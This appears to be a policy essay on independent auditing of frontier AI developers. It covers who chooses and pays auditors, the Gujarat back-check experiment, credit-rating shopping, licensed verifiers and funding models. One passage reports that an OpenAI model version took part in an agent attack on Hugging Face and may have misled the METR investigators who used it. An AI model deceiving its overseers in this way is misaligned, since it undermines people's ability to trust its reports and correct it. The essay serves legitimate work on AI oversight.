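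The proposal's board is meant to resist pressure from the AI industry, from auditors and from any one government. The PCAOB illustrates the danger from a single government, because its levy protected it from the firms it inspects but not from the officials who appoint its members. Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026) reported that the Trump administration gave the board new leadership in February 2026. An attempt in Congress to dismantle the PCAOB as a separate body failed in 2025, and a former board member, Christina Ho, has since proposed that the SEC absorb it within three years, according to Thomson Reuters' *Former PCAOB board member calls for sweeping reforms to audit regulator*. Ho argues for democratic control, since a government agency would answer to Congress for its budget and follow the usual procedures for making rules.

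Giving several governments a say in appointments to the oversight body's board would make it harder for any one of them to control it. It would also complicate enforcement, because fines and compulsory inspections depend on national law, and a government may be reluctant to let a board chosen partly by foreign states punish its own companies. The body could set common standards and accredit auditors internationally while each country handled enforcement, but a government could then decline to act on findings it disliked.

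Legislation may take years. In the meantime, Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public analysis of auditors' work, published at least quarterly. The analysts would examine how much auditing capacity exists, whether reports are detailed enough for others to reproduce, and whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. This would raise the chance of detecting a lenient report without requiring a new law. But the only penalty would be embarrassment, and some of the money would again come from the companies under audit.

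### Minimal audits

Critics of compulsory audits fear that companies will buy the cheapest audit that satisfies the law and that auditors will learn to just complete a checklist. Brundage and colleagues take this danger seriously. Once a measure becomes a target, people work to meet it and neglect its purpose. Standards also tend to take years to change, while AI models change within months. But loose standards make it easier for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor.

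Financial auditing offers some evidence for the fear. In *The Impact of the PCAOB Individual Engagement Inspection Process* (2018), Daniel Aobdia used confidential inspection data to study how audit firms responded to the results of individual inspections. After inspectors found a serious deficiency in an audit, auditors put more effort into that audit and into uninspected audits by the same offices or partners. After an audit passed, they tended to reduce their effort. Inspection seems to have pulled auditors towards the level of effort needed to pass, which helps where the work was poor but may do harm where it was better than required.

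The effect of a legal duty to be audited depends on what developers would do without it. A developer that now invites thorough audits might settle for the legal minimum, to the public's loss, while one that allows none would have to open its records to an auditor. Which effect is larger depends on how many developers are in each group and how high the minimum is. The law can limit the loss by leaving room for deeper voluntary audits and by requiring auditors to state in each report how much assurance it provides, so that customers and insurers can tell a thorough audit from a superficial one.

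In Illinois, auditors will check each developer against its own framework, and a developer that breaks its framework can be fined. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise the developer to promise less. The Act limits this somewhat by requiring the framework to address all ten subjects and the developer to publish and justify any material change within 30 days. But a vague framework could meet those requirements and give the auditor very little to test. Baseline standards from the state, as California's experts recommend, would address this more directly than stricter auditors could.

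Brundage and colleagues suggest that standards fix the goals of an audit and let auditors choose and update the methods. An auditor would have to establish, for instance, whether a developer can detect the theft of its model, but could change the tests as attacks changed. Choosing the tests requires judgement, which only someone with comparable skill and access can review afterwards. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to automate procedures wherever feasible, which would help a small profession keep up with fast-changing models. George Botic, then the PCAOB's acting chair, warned accountants in December 2025 that relying too heavily on AI could erode the qualities that make an auditor effective, according to CFO Brew's *Acting PCAOB chair defends embattled PCAOB* (2025). An auditor of AI developers that ran the same automated tests for every client could end up following a checklist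 instead of using judgement. Inspectors would be most likely to notice this if they repeated part of the work by different methods, without telling the auditor which part.

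## Who chooses the auditor

The Illinois Act lets each developer pick its own auditor. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote California's registry law, says she has heard evaluators admit that they watch their words: "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." In the same article, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, warns that AI audits could repeat the mistakes of the bond-rating business.

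### How banks shopped for ratings

A credit rating agency grades bonds and similar investments by how likely they are to pay out. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into securities to sell to investors, and paid the agencies to grade them. Securities with the top grade, AAA, were easy to sell.

Banks in this market could shop for a lenient auditor without bribing anyone. A bank could show a planned bundle to several agencies and learn roughly what grade each would give. The policy researcher Keller Scholl recounts in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that if an analyst thought a bundle did not deserve AAA, the bank went to a more compliant competitor. The strict agency lost the fee, and investors might never hear of its doubts. An agency that lost enough deals could win them back by relaxing its standards, and its rivals then had to relax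 theirs to keep up. The agencies had little to fear from the penalties for bad ratings, which, according to Scholl, came about a decade later and were never large enough to threaten a firm's survival.

Shopping for an auditor can mislead the public even when every auditor is honest. Suppose an AI model has a fault that should make it fail its audit, and each of five auditors has an independent 20% chance of missing it. The model passes 20% of the time if the developer has to use one auditor drawn at random, but 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵) if the developer can hire all five and publish only the best report.

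*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) summarises two studies of credit ratings that fit this account. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared how two teams at the same agency assessed collateralised debt obligations, a complicated kind of loan bundle. The internal surveillance team was more accurate than the business-oriented team that issued ratings, and the gap between their assessments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared the ratings that two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors, gave to the same companies. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

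Neither study documents a bank rejecting a strict agency. Strobl and Xia come closer to isolating the conflict of interest, because both agencies rated the same companies. The agencies may have used different methods, but that alone would not explain why the gap between their ratings was larger when more business was at stake.

Reformers first tried to change when agencies were paid. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the agencies that required upfront payment, which made their income less dependent on giving a grade the bank liked. In 2010 the US Senate voted for an amendment by Senator Al Franken that would have created a board to decide which agency gave a new loan bundle its first rating. The final Dodd-Frank Act, the main US financial reform after the crisis, instead required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea. The commission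 published its study in 2012 and held a public discussion in 2013, but it did not set up the system. Issuers went on choosing their raters, so assignment was never tested in the credit rating market.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best test of assigning auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting factories have had to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Each factory hires and pays an auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and the state's pollution control board.

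The system's rules already included many of the safeguards that legislators now propose for AI. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row and could lose their certification for an inaccurate report. Yet regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants that disclosed a price had paid about 24,000 rupees (some $480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000. Some auditors evidently reported measurements they had never taken.

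With the board's cooperation, Duflo and colleagues took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to use private auditors. They drew 233 at random for a new system and left the other 240 to hire auditors as before. The new system ran through 2009 and 2010 and had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
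- Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They came unannounced and measured the same pollutants in the same places, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, an auditor's pay depended on how well its readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

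Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some of the plants that still hired their own auditors. This let the researchers compare reported and actual pollution under both systems.

| | Plant hires the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of "compliant" readings in audits over back-checks, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
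| Average under-reporting, all pollutants | 0.30 standard deviations | 0.09 standard deviations |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, the solid matter in chimney smoke, but the back-checks showed that 59% exceeded it. The auditors seem to have favoured figures just below the limit because these showed compliance without looking suspiciously good. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80% across all pollutants but did not end them, as the 39% of particulate readings just below the limit shows.

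Nine audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and 15 did in the second. Within the same firm, readings showed compliance 18 percentage points less often at assigned plants than at plants that had hired the firm. The new system therefore changed how the same firms behaved, rather than only attracting honest auditors.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. The fall came mostly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants. These plants risked the most from an honest report, because the board threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. The share of readings within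 the limit hardly changed. The average effect also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. It shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, although they had good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report for the experiment's funder, includes a preliminary analysis of a separate trial that doubled government inspections from about two to four a year. The board cited more plants for violations, but pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers attributed this to the several steps that still lay between an inspection and a sanction.

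### Why nobody knows which part worked

Every plant under the new system got all the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. The sample was too small to test them separately, and Duflo and colleagues doubted that some would work alone. A fixed fee from a pool would not stop plants from seeking out a lenient auditor. Back-checks would be a weak deterrent if a reputation for leniency still brought in clients. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of measurement.

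Pay for accuracy and back-checks may have each mattered separately. Reported pollution at plants under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the other plants, just when pay for accuracy began. Auditors who had recently faced a back-check at a plant that hired them also reported more accurately at such plants, perhaps because they realised checks could happen there too. However, the researchers did not randomise the timing of either change, so something else may explain the results.

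A legislator who wants to copy Gujarat should therefore copy the combination, which works on both sides of the softening condition at once.

### How far the result carries to AI

Pollution is measured in an agreed unit by a standard method, so an auditor and a back-checker who sample the same pipe within two weeks ought to get similar figures. A large and consistent gap points to carelessness or fraud. A gap between two tests of an AI model is harder to interpret. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* cites an OpenAI guide to third-party evaluations, according to which a model's performance depends on the tools, memory and budget that the tester gives it. Two honest evaluators with different set-ups could therefore reach different conclusions about whether a model can break into a bank.

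If disagreeing with a back-checker does not prove that an auditor was lenient, a pay formula like Gujarat's would penalise honest auditors along with lenient ones. Auditors might also learn to guess what the back-checker would find instead of looking for faults that nobody else has thought of. An auditor that discovers a new way around a model's safeguards would look inaccurate if the back-checker missed it.

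Some parts of an AI audit are easier to check than others. A second auditor can check whether the first ran the tests it reported, whether the logs match the published scores and whether the model it tested was the one the developer released. Back-checks like these could deter auditors from reporting tests they never ran, which resembles the worst abuse in Gujarat, where auditors reported pollution readings without taking samples. They would do less to stop an auditor from running every test properly and then describing an alarming result as manageable.

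The number of available auditors also matters. In its first year the experiment had 42 audit firms available, and more volunteered than it needed. Frontier AI has a handful of comparable organisations, whose staff often know one another. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors in a concentrated market may guard their reputations more carefully, but add that recent American history shows concentration is not enough to keep reports honest. They also warn that back-checkers might begin to collude with auditors over a period longer than two years. That danger is greater in a small profession, where back-checkers may later have their own audits checked by their peers.

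Finally, plants in Gujarat cleaned up because the board punished the worst offenders. More truthful AI audits would change less where the largest developers could treat the fine as a minor expense. The Gujarat results are good evidence that assigned and back-checked AI auditors would report matters of record more truthfully. They are weaker evidence that auditors would judge risk better or that models would be safer.

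### Competing licensed verifiers

Other reformers want auditors to compete, with government licences to keep the competition honest. Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI alignment and governance at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, call their version "regulatory markets". Developers would have to buy oversight from private regulators, which the government would license and hold to account for safety outcomes. The policy analyst Dean Ball proposed a related scheme, and the non-profit Fathom turned it into model legislation, according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

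In Fathom's version, the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses several IVOs. A developer can volunteer for verification, and if it passes, it gains a mark of trust and a clearer legal position. Scholl notes that Fathom left out one of Hadfield and Clark's safeguards, which would have let a private regulator penalise a client without losing all of the client's fees.

In 2026 Connecticut authorised a pilot with up to five approved independent verification organisations (IVOs). Their certificates will help companies in court but won't shield them completely. The FRONTIER Act, which members of the US House introduced in July, keeps the draft Great American AI Act's requirement for licensed IVOs. According to AI Frontiers, developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers under such schemes.

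Andrew Freedman, Fathom's co-founder and chief executive, argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law, so a statute that prescribed a particular test would soon be out of date. In a Fathom statement on the FRONTIER Act, he calls instead for competing verifiers that are "accountable for real-world outcomes". The bill would set the goal of adequately mitigating catastrophic risk and let verifiers improve their methods. Freedman has also argued that independent verifiers could separate technical facts from political decisions about what to do with them.

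The case for having verifiers is stronger than the case for letting developers choose among them. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) point out that the public learned of the summer 2026 hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic only because the companies disclosed them. An auditor assigned to the companies could fill that gap as well as one they hired. Freedman states in *Fathom on Private AI Governance* that Fathom takes no corporate donations, so it has no obvious financial reason to side with the companies.

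Scholl thinks government-certified verifiers would compete on speed and price rather than thoroughness, because doing more than the legal minimum would take more of their clients' time and money. The credit rating agencies also had government certification, and they still gave AAA grades to bad loans. In many industries customers demand thorough checks, because they don't want to buy, for example, a building that might burn down. But much of the harm from an AI disaster would fall on people other than the buyer, so some buyers might see light verification as a sign that the developer had concentrated on useful features.

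Scholl also doubts that the government would take away a licence when it should. Governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms for fear of leaving too few, and the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of only $745,000. The problem would be worse in AI, because if Connecticut approved five IVOs and then expelled one, it would lose a fifth of its verifiers.

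Holding verifiers accountable for outcomes would not expose a poor one quickly, because catastrophes are too rare. Suppose that careful verification leaves a developer with a 1% yearly chance of causing a disaster, and lenient verification leaves it with 2%. After five years, the careful verifier's client has about a 95% chance of a clean record, and the lenient verifier's client about 90%. The lenient verifier's record would usually look just as good, despite twice the yearly risk. The government would therefore need to inspect verifiers' work as well as count accidents.

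Auditors can still compete when they are assigned to clients, which weakens Scholl's objection to random assignment. He argues that assigning verifiers at random, as reformers proposed for credit ratings, would remove the competition that is supposed to improve their methods. In Gujarat, plants could not choose their auditors, but in the second year the auditors competed for higher rates of pay, which went to the most accurate half. A government could likewise give accurate AI auditors more work or better fees, if it could measure accuracy.

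Duflo and colleagues also found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more even in Gujarat's unreformed market, so competition did not reward only leniency. But that market still produced many false reports. Fathom has narrowed its claim. By June 2026 it favoured compulsory verification for catastrophic risks and a voluntary system for ordinary harm to people and property, and it conceded that a competitive marketplace suits the voluntary system better.

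### Paying auditors for vigilance

*Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) presents a game-theoretic model in which a government fails to make auditors diligent by paying them a bounty for every violation they find. The scheme seems natural because it costs nothing unless an auditor finds something.

The model has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies, which tend over time to copy whoever earns more. Each auditor first decides whether to invest in good tests, which reduce its profit by one unit and catch an unsafe company 60% of the time. Cheap tests cost nothing extra and catch no unsafe companies. The companies race to bring a new AI system to market. Skipping safety work makes a company faster but risks a disaster, and a company caught skipping it must slow to half the speed of a safe one. Companies can see how good their auditor is before they decide how careful to be.

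The government cannot tell good auditors from bad ones in advance. Under what Bova calls adversarial incentives, the government pays an auditor 1.2 units for catching an unsafe company. Under vigilant incentives, it pays every auditor 1.2 units per company but takes the money back if it finds that the auditor missed unsafe behaviour. The table shows an auditor's profit under each scheme.

| How companies behave | Bounty, good tests | Bounty, cheap tests | Vigilance, good tests | Vigilance, cheap tests |
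|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe only when the auditor is good | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

Under the bounty, a good auditor deters its clients from unsafe behaviour, so it catches nobody and earns no reward. It therefore switches to cheap tests, and the companies go back to neglecting safety. Raising the bounty does not help, because a good auditor still has nobody to catch. A bounty may also tempt auditors to exaggerate or invent faults.

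Vigilant incentives pay good auditors for the accidents and violations that their presence prevents. The payment has to exceed one unit, the extra cost of good tests. Even then, the system does not settle permanently. If companies become safe regardless of who audits them, auditors earn 1.2 units from cheap tests and 0.2 from good ones. Auditors then switch to cheap tests, and unsafe companies can return.

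The scheme also requires the government to find out what auditors missed. The figures in the table assume that it always does. If it found only half of the failures, an auditor with cheap tests could expect to keep 0.6 units, three times what one with good tests earns. The payment would then have to exceed two units for good tests to be worthwhile. Bova therefore treats independent government monitoring as essential and private auditing as a complement to it. In the model, a government that regulated companies directly would prevent more unsafe behaviour than auditors would, but it would also slow companies down where the risk was too small to justify it.

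These results come from a simulation with assumed values, and two of its features limit how much legislators can learn from it about frontier AI. The benefits of rewarding auditors weaken when the market has around ten AI companies instead of 50. The simulated companies also adjust their behaviour to the auditor they have, but they do not look for a more lenient one. If developers could shop for auditors, vigilant incentives would have to outweigh what an auditor could gain by being lenient, unless someone other than the developer chose the auditor.

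### Assignment by the state

CalMatters reported that Hadfield was one of the four experts who advised California to consider assigning auditors itself. Supporters of licensed private verifiers therefore need not insist that developers choose their own auditors. The companies have taken different positions. Anthropic (2026) wants governments to require developers to use external evaluators, and Fathom reports that Anthropic's plan includes safeguards against shopping for lenient ones. Fathom says OpenAI's proposal would let developers hire their own auditors.

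To see how assignment might work, suppose eight developers each need one audit a year and five qualified auditors can each do two. The auditors can then do ten audits a year, and the developers need eight.

With a rota, the state publishes an order and each auditor moves to the next developer when its term ends. If terms last three years, an auditor that leaves a developer will not return for 12 years, so it has almost no future audit business there to protect. But because the order is public, a developer could offer its next auditor consulting work a year before its term starts, or rush a risky model through its audit before a strict auditor arrives.

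A lottery makes this harder, especially if the state holds the draw shortly before the work starts. The odds should reflect each auditor's capacity, as in Gujarat, where the researchers assigned plants to audit firms in proportion to the number of certified teams each firm had. With five auditors, however, a few conflicts of interest can make the draw predictable. If two already do other work for the developer, only three are left. A developer could even hire the strictest auditors for small consulting jobs to disqualify them. The state could prevent this by barring auditors in the draw from taking other paid work from any frontier developer, though some might then decline to take part.

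Matching auditors to models by expertise would send auditors who understand biology to a model that might help make pathogens, and specialists in hacking to a model that can attack computer networks. This gives the best fit, but if there are only five auditors, each job may have only one plausible candidate. The auditor and developer would then know they will work together every year, much as if the developer had chosen the auditor. Matching also gives officials discretion, which they could use to send the harshest auditor to a company the government dislikes.

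The state could combine the methods by choosing a lead auditor by lot and then matching specialists to particular risks. The lead would be responsible for the overall verdict, and no developer could know in advance who the lead would be. Specialists would still meet the same developers repeatedly, but none would control the whole report.

Developers will probably ask for a veto, since they have to give the auditor access to their most secret work. Even if each of eight developers could strike only one name from a list of five auditors, they might all strike the strictest. That auditor would get no work, and the other four would learn that strict auditors lose business. A developer should therefore have to show a specific problem, such as a security lapse or a tie to a competitor, and someone else should decide whether it is serious enough.

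Assignment also reduces continuity. An auditor needs time to learn how a developer trains its models, where it keeps its records and whom to ask. If this took three months, an auditor new to the developer would spend a quarter of a one-year term on it, but about 8% of a three-year term. A newcomer would spend most of an engagement as short as Apollo's four months at OpenAI this way. Duflo and colleagues note that financial auditors also need time to learn a client's books, and suggest assignments of more than one year for complex work.

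Longer terms allow auditors and the developer's staff to become friends, but they need not bring back the fear of dismissal. The term should be fixed and non-renewable, and the developer should not be able to end it early. Limiting how long the relationship lasts is not enough by itself. Gujarat's auditors already had to leave a plant after three years, and they still filed false reports while the plants hired them.

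Changing auditors often also spreads sensitive information, because each new auditor learns where a developer's defences are weak. Over a full rota, all five auditors would have examined all eight companies. Companies may also cooperate less. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that assessors may struggle to win support for deeper changes when a company undergoes an assessment only to satisfy the law. This could be even harder for an auditor that the company did not choose.

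The tightest limit is the number of auditors. With the two spare places in the example, the state could repeat a quarter of the audits as back-checks, close to Gujarat's rate of 20%. If one auditor then lost its licence, only eight places would remain. Every developer could still be audited, provided no conflicts of interest prevented it, but the back-checks would stop. If a second auditor left, two developers would have no auditor. The state would therefore be under pressure to keep a bad auditor.

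A state that was not ready to assign every audit could let developers choose their regular auditors and assign only the two repeat audits. Developers would keep auditors that knew them, and officials would make only two matches a year. But the penalties for leniency would have to be much heavier. In the invented example of the softening condition, a hired auditor expects to lose $3 million by being honest. If there were a one-in-four chance of a repeat audit, and the repeat always exposed leniency, the penalty would have to exceed $12 million to deter leniency. A $5 million penalty was enough when an outside body assigned the auditor.

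## Who pays for the audit

An auditor that a developer cannot dismiss may still depend on that developer for its fee. The Gujarat researchers dealt with this by paying randomly assigned auditors from a central pool. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that frontier AI has "no settled system for funding independent evaluation". An auditor's independence depends on who provides the money, who sets the amount and who can stop it.

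| Source of money | Who sets the amount | Who can stop it | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's fee | Developer and auditor, by contract | The developer | The auditor may soften findings to keep the client |
| Free model credits | The developer | The developer | The evaluator comes to rely on gifts from a company it tests |
| Philanthropy | Donors | Donors, usually when a grant ends | Donors lose interest, or own shares in a developer |
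| Voluntary pooled fund | Contributing companies and the fund's board | Each company, for its own share | Companies leave, or control the board |
| Compulsory levy | The legislature, or a body it authorises | The legislature | Companies lobby over the rate; the state gains influence |
| Public budget | Government and legislature | Government and legislature | Politicians cut it |
| Insurer | The insurer, out of the developer's premium | The insurer, or a developer that changes insurer | The insurer cares only about losses it has to cover |

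### Fees from the developer

A developer can start paying an auditor directly at once, because this requires no new law or institution. Anthropic said it was paying Accenture itself because the work was urgent, but that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

Accenture, like Anthropic, expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. That should make its evaluators more capable, but Accenture can earn the money back only if AI companies, or the governments that oversee them, keep buying evaluations. The investment therefore raises V, the term in the softening condition for the value of staying on good terms with developers.

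On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter on what would make such evaluators independent. They wrote that frontier developers should not own or govern an evaluator, have other significant commercial business with it, or make its payment depend on its findings. Accenture runs a joint business group with Anthropic, which is hard to reconcile with the condition on other commercial business.

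The laws in Illinois and California forbid payment that depends on the result, but a developer can still hire someone else after an unfavourable report. California's registry law also bars auditors from taking on a covered audit if a financial interest "would reasonably be expected to impair objectivity", according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. A strict regulator could apply this to a firm that depends on one client for its income, although the law is clearly written for auditors paid by their clients.

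Secret payments can damage even good work. In November 2024 the research non-profit Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. A month later OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 25.2% of the problems; no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had helped to pay for the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch's contract had forbidden it to reveal this earlier, and that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding.

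OpenAI had also received many of the problems and solutions, and had promised verbally not to train its models on them. Epoch's lead mathematician believed OpenAI's score was accurate but could not vouch for it until Epoch had tested the model on problems OpenAI had not seen. The episode does not show that the money changed any result. But readers cannot take a payment into account if they don't know about it, so an evaluator should refuse any contract that requires it to keep a payment secret.

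Some evaluators raise money from investors. Vals AI, a for-profit start-up that tests how well AI models do industry-specific work, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026, according to CNBC (2026). Investors expect a return, so the company will eventually need enough paying customers to provide one. If those customers are businesses choosing a model, they will want accurate results, much like the investors who paid for one of the credit ratings that Strobl and Xia compared. If they are AI developers, Vals AI will face the same pressure as any auditor that depends on income from the companies it audits. Fathom's Andrew Freedman told CNBC that such dependence could lead evaluators to "start rubber-stamping stuff".

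### How much income may come from one client?

Financial auditing rules treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence if it regularly provides more than a set share of the firm's income. The limit is about 10% for listed companies in Britain and about 15% in the international code of ethics for accountants.

If every client pays the same fee, an auditor needs at least seven clients to get less than 15% of its income from each, and at least 11 to get less than 10%. The United States has about five leading developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. An auditor that worked for all five and had no other income would get 20% from each. An auditor that could do only two audits a year, as in the earlier example, would get half of its income from each developer it audited.

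Outside income can bring the share down. If an auditor has n clients that each pay a fee F, and s is the highest share of its income that one client may provide, it needs outside income of at least

**F × (1/s − n)**

The table applies this to an invented fee of $5 million.

| Number of developers as clients | Outside income needed for a 15% limit | Outside income needed for a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|
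| 1 | $28.3m | $45m |
| 2 | $23.3m | $40m |
| 5 | $8.3m | $25m |
| 7 | None | $15m |

An auditor with two clients would have to get 70% of its income elsewhere to meet the 15% limit, and 80% to meet the 10% limit. A small specialist could do this only with large donations, public money or a substantial business outside frontier AI.

A large consulting or accounting firm passes the test easily because it has many other clients, but the people doing the audit may still not be independent. Faculty, the Accenture business that leads the work at Anthropic, could depend on the contract far more than its parent company does. A useful limit would therefore apply to the whole firm, the unit that does the audit, and the pay of the people who lead it. It would also count all the firm's business with the developer, because an auditor can fear losing a consulting contract as much as an audit fee.

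### Free model credits

METR avoids charging fees. Its report on the attack on Hugging Face, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), states that METR took no payment from OpenAI. But the investigation used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI for its models, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). METR used the credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol read the records of about 1,200 agents. A version of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them. TNW points out that OpenAI had supplied both the tool and the funding for an inquiry into itself.

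METR could easily have covered the $400,000 itself. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, and $400,000 is less than 0.6% of that. Ten such investigations a year would cost $4 million at the same prices. If METR bought the credits, it would no longer be accepting a gift, but it would still need the developer's permission, which it cannot buy, to use an unreleased model.

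METR says it uses "significant free tokens" for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Tokens are the small pieces of text that models process, and companies charge for model use by the token. Barnes wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that several companies provided free access even when METR was not evaluating their models.

Giving an evaluator free credits to test the developer's own model is like a company letting an accountant see its books, and the evaluator gains little that it could use elsewhere. Free credits for everyday research and programming save the evaluator money, so it has something to lose if the developer takes offence. An evaluator could accept credits for testing and pay for its everyday use itself. A law could also require developers to supply whatever computing an audit of their models needs. TNW notes that California's law on independent verification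 organisations (IVOs) and the EU's new scientific panel of 60 experts leave open who pays for that computing.

### Philanthropy

At its present size, METR can do without developers' fees. Its new funding commitments of $71 million are more than five times the $13.6 million in contributions that CNBC reports it received in 2024. They would cover four years of salaries even if all 35 or so employees earned the highest advertised salary that Business Standard reports, for a total of $17.6 million a year.

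METR's first large grant came from the Audacious Project, a group of donors that includes the Gates Foundation and MacKenzie Scott. In October 2024 the group committed about $38 million to METR and the research organisation RAND for tools to test frontier models and for evaluations before release (RAND, 2024). METR has since gained funding from other foundations, wealthy individuals and several pooled charitable funds. With this many donors, METR could lose one without serious harm unless that donor gives much more than the rest, but its list of supporters does not show how much each gives. Epoch AI does publish the amounts of its larger donations, including $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 (Epoch AI, *Our funding*).

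METR has tightened its donation rules as its work has become more prominent. It was once open to donations from AI companies' employees if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. It now refuses any donation made or directed by employees of frontier developers. The change probably costs METR money, because many people who worry about AI and can afford large donations became rich by working at these companies.

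AVERI is less strict about who funds it. Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, launched the non-profit in January 2026. Fortune reported at the time that it had raised $7.5 million and had accepted donations from current and former employees of frontier developers, though not from executives. AVERI promotes audits but does not conduct them, so it writes no audit reports that it could soften for a donor's employer. Its proposals for how audits should work could still favour the industry.

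A ban on employees' donations does not cover donors who own shares in a developer. The Straits Times reports that critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, which can be true even if it has those ties. A donor with a large stake in a developer would lose money if an evaluator's report reduced the developer's value, even if the developer had no part in the donation. Evaluators could deal with this by publishing major donors' holdings in AI companies along with the amounts they give.

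Donors can also stop giving. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) calls philanthropic support unpredictable and too small for a growing system of assessments. Philanthropy suits the development of new tests, which nobody else may want to pay for. It makes less sense for compulsory yearly audits, because charities would be permanently covering a routine cost for some of the world's richest companies.

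### A pooled industry fund

Koivula and Tlaie want frontier developers to pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Leading companies' capital spending is $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million, similar to what the largest American companies pay for financial audits. Contributions would rise as companies spent more on AI, and philanthropists could add to them.

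The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, would bring together the fund's first members and supply the initial money. An independent non-profit would then run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. This arrangement would also ease concerns about competition law, which can arise when rivals pool their money. The fund would set minimum qualifications for assessors, approve methods and update them as the technology changed. Assessors would have to move on from a company after a set period.

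Anthropic's June 2026 framework for governments recommends government or pooled funding so that evaluators can remain "financially independent of any given developer", and lists a common industry fund among possible safeguards. Such a fund would make an evaluator independent of each developer but not of developers as a group. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists suggests that companies and governments both contribute, according to Jefferson Public Radio. If governments paid a substantial share, the companies could not close the fund by leaving together.

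In a voluntary fund, the largest contributors have the most power. Suppose one company spends $100 billion a year and seven others spend $19 billion each. If each contributed 0.05% of its spending, the fund would receive $116.5 million a year, and the largest company would provide $50 million of it, or 43%. After a harsh report, that company could threaten to leave. If it left, the fund would have to cut its work by more than two-fifths or persuade the others to pay more. The company could cite a tight budget or a disagreement about the fund's strategy without mentioning the report.

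Contracts could reduce this danger by committing each company for five years, with payment in advance. A company that wanted to punish the fund would then have to wait until its term ended, and by then the auditors might have moved on to other developers. The fund could also build up a reserve large enough to replace its biggest contributor's money for a year or two. But no contract can force a company to renew or a new developer to join.

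Capital spending is also an awkward basis for contributions. A developer that builds its own data centres has large capital costs, while one that rents computing power from a cloud company may record much of that cost as an ordinary expense. Two developers that train equally powerful models could therefore pay very different amounts. Basing contributions on total spending on computing power, whether bought or rented, would be fairer, but companies would have to disclose more about their contracts.

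### A compulsory levy

A levy makes the contribution a legal duty, so a company cannot stop paying after a bad report. The sums are small for this industry. Suppose, as before, that eight developers each need one audit a year and that a second auditor repeats two of them. The costs below are invented, except for the computing figure, which is the value of the credits in METR's investigation.

| Item | Yearly cost |
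|---|---|
| Eight audits at $5m each | $40m |
| Two repeat audits at $5m each | $10m |
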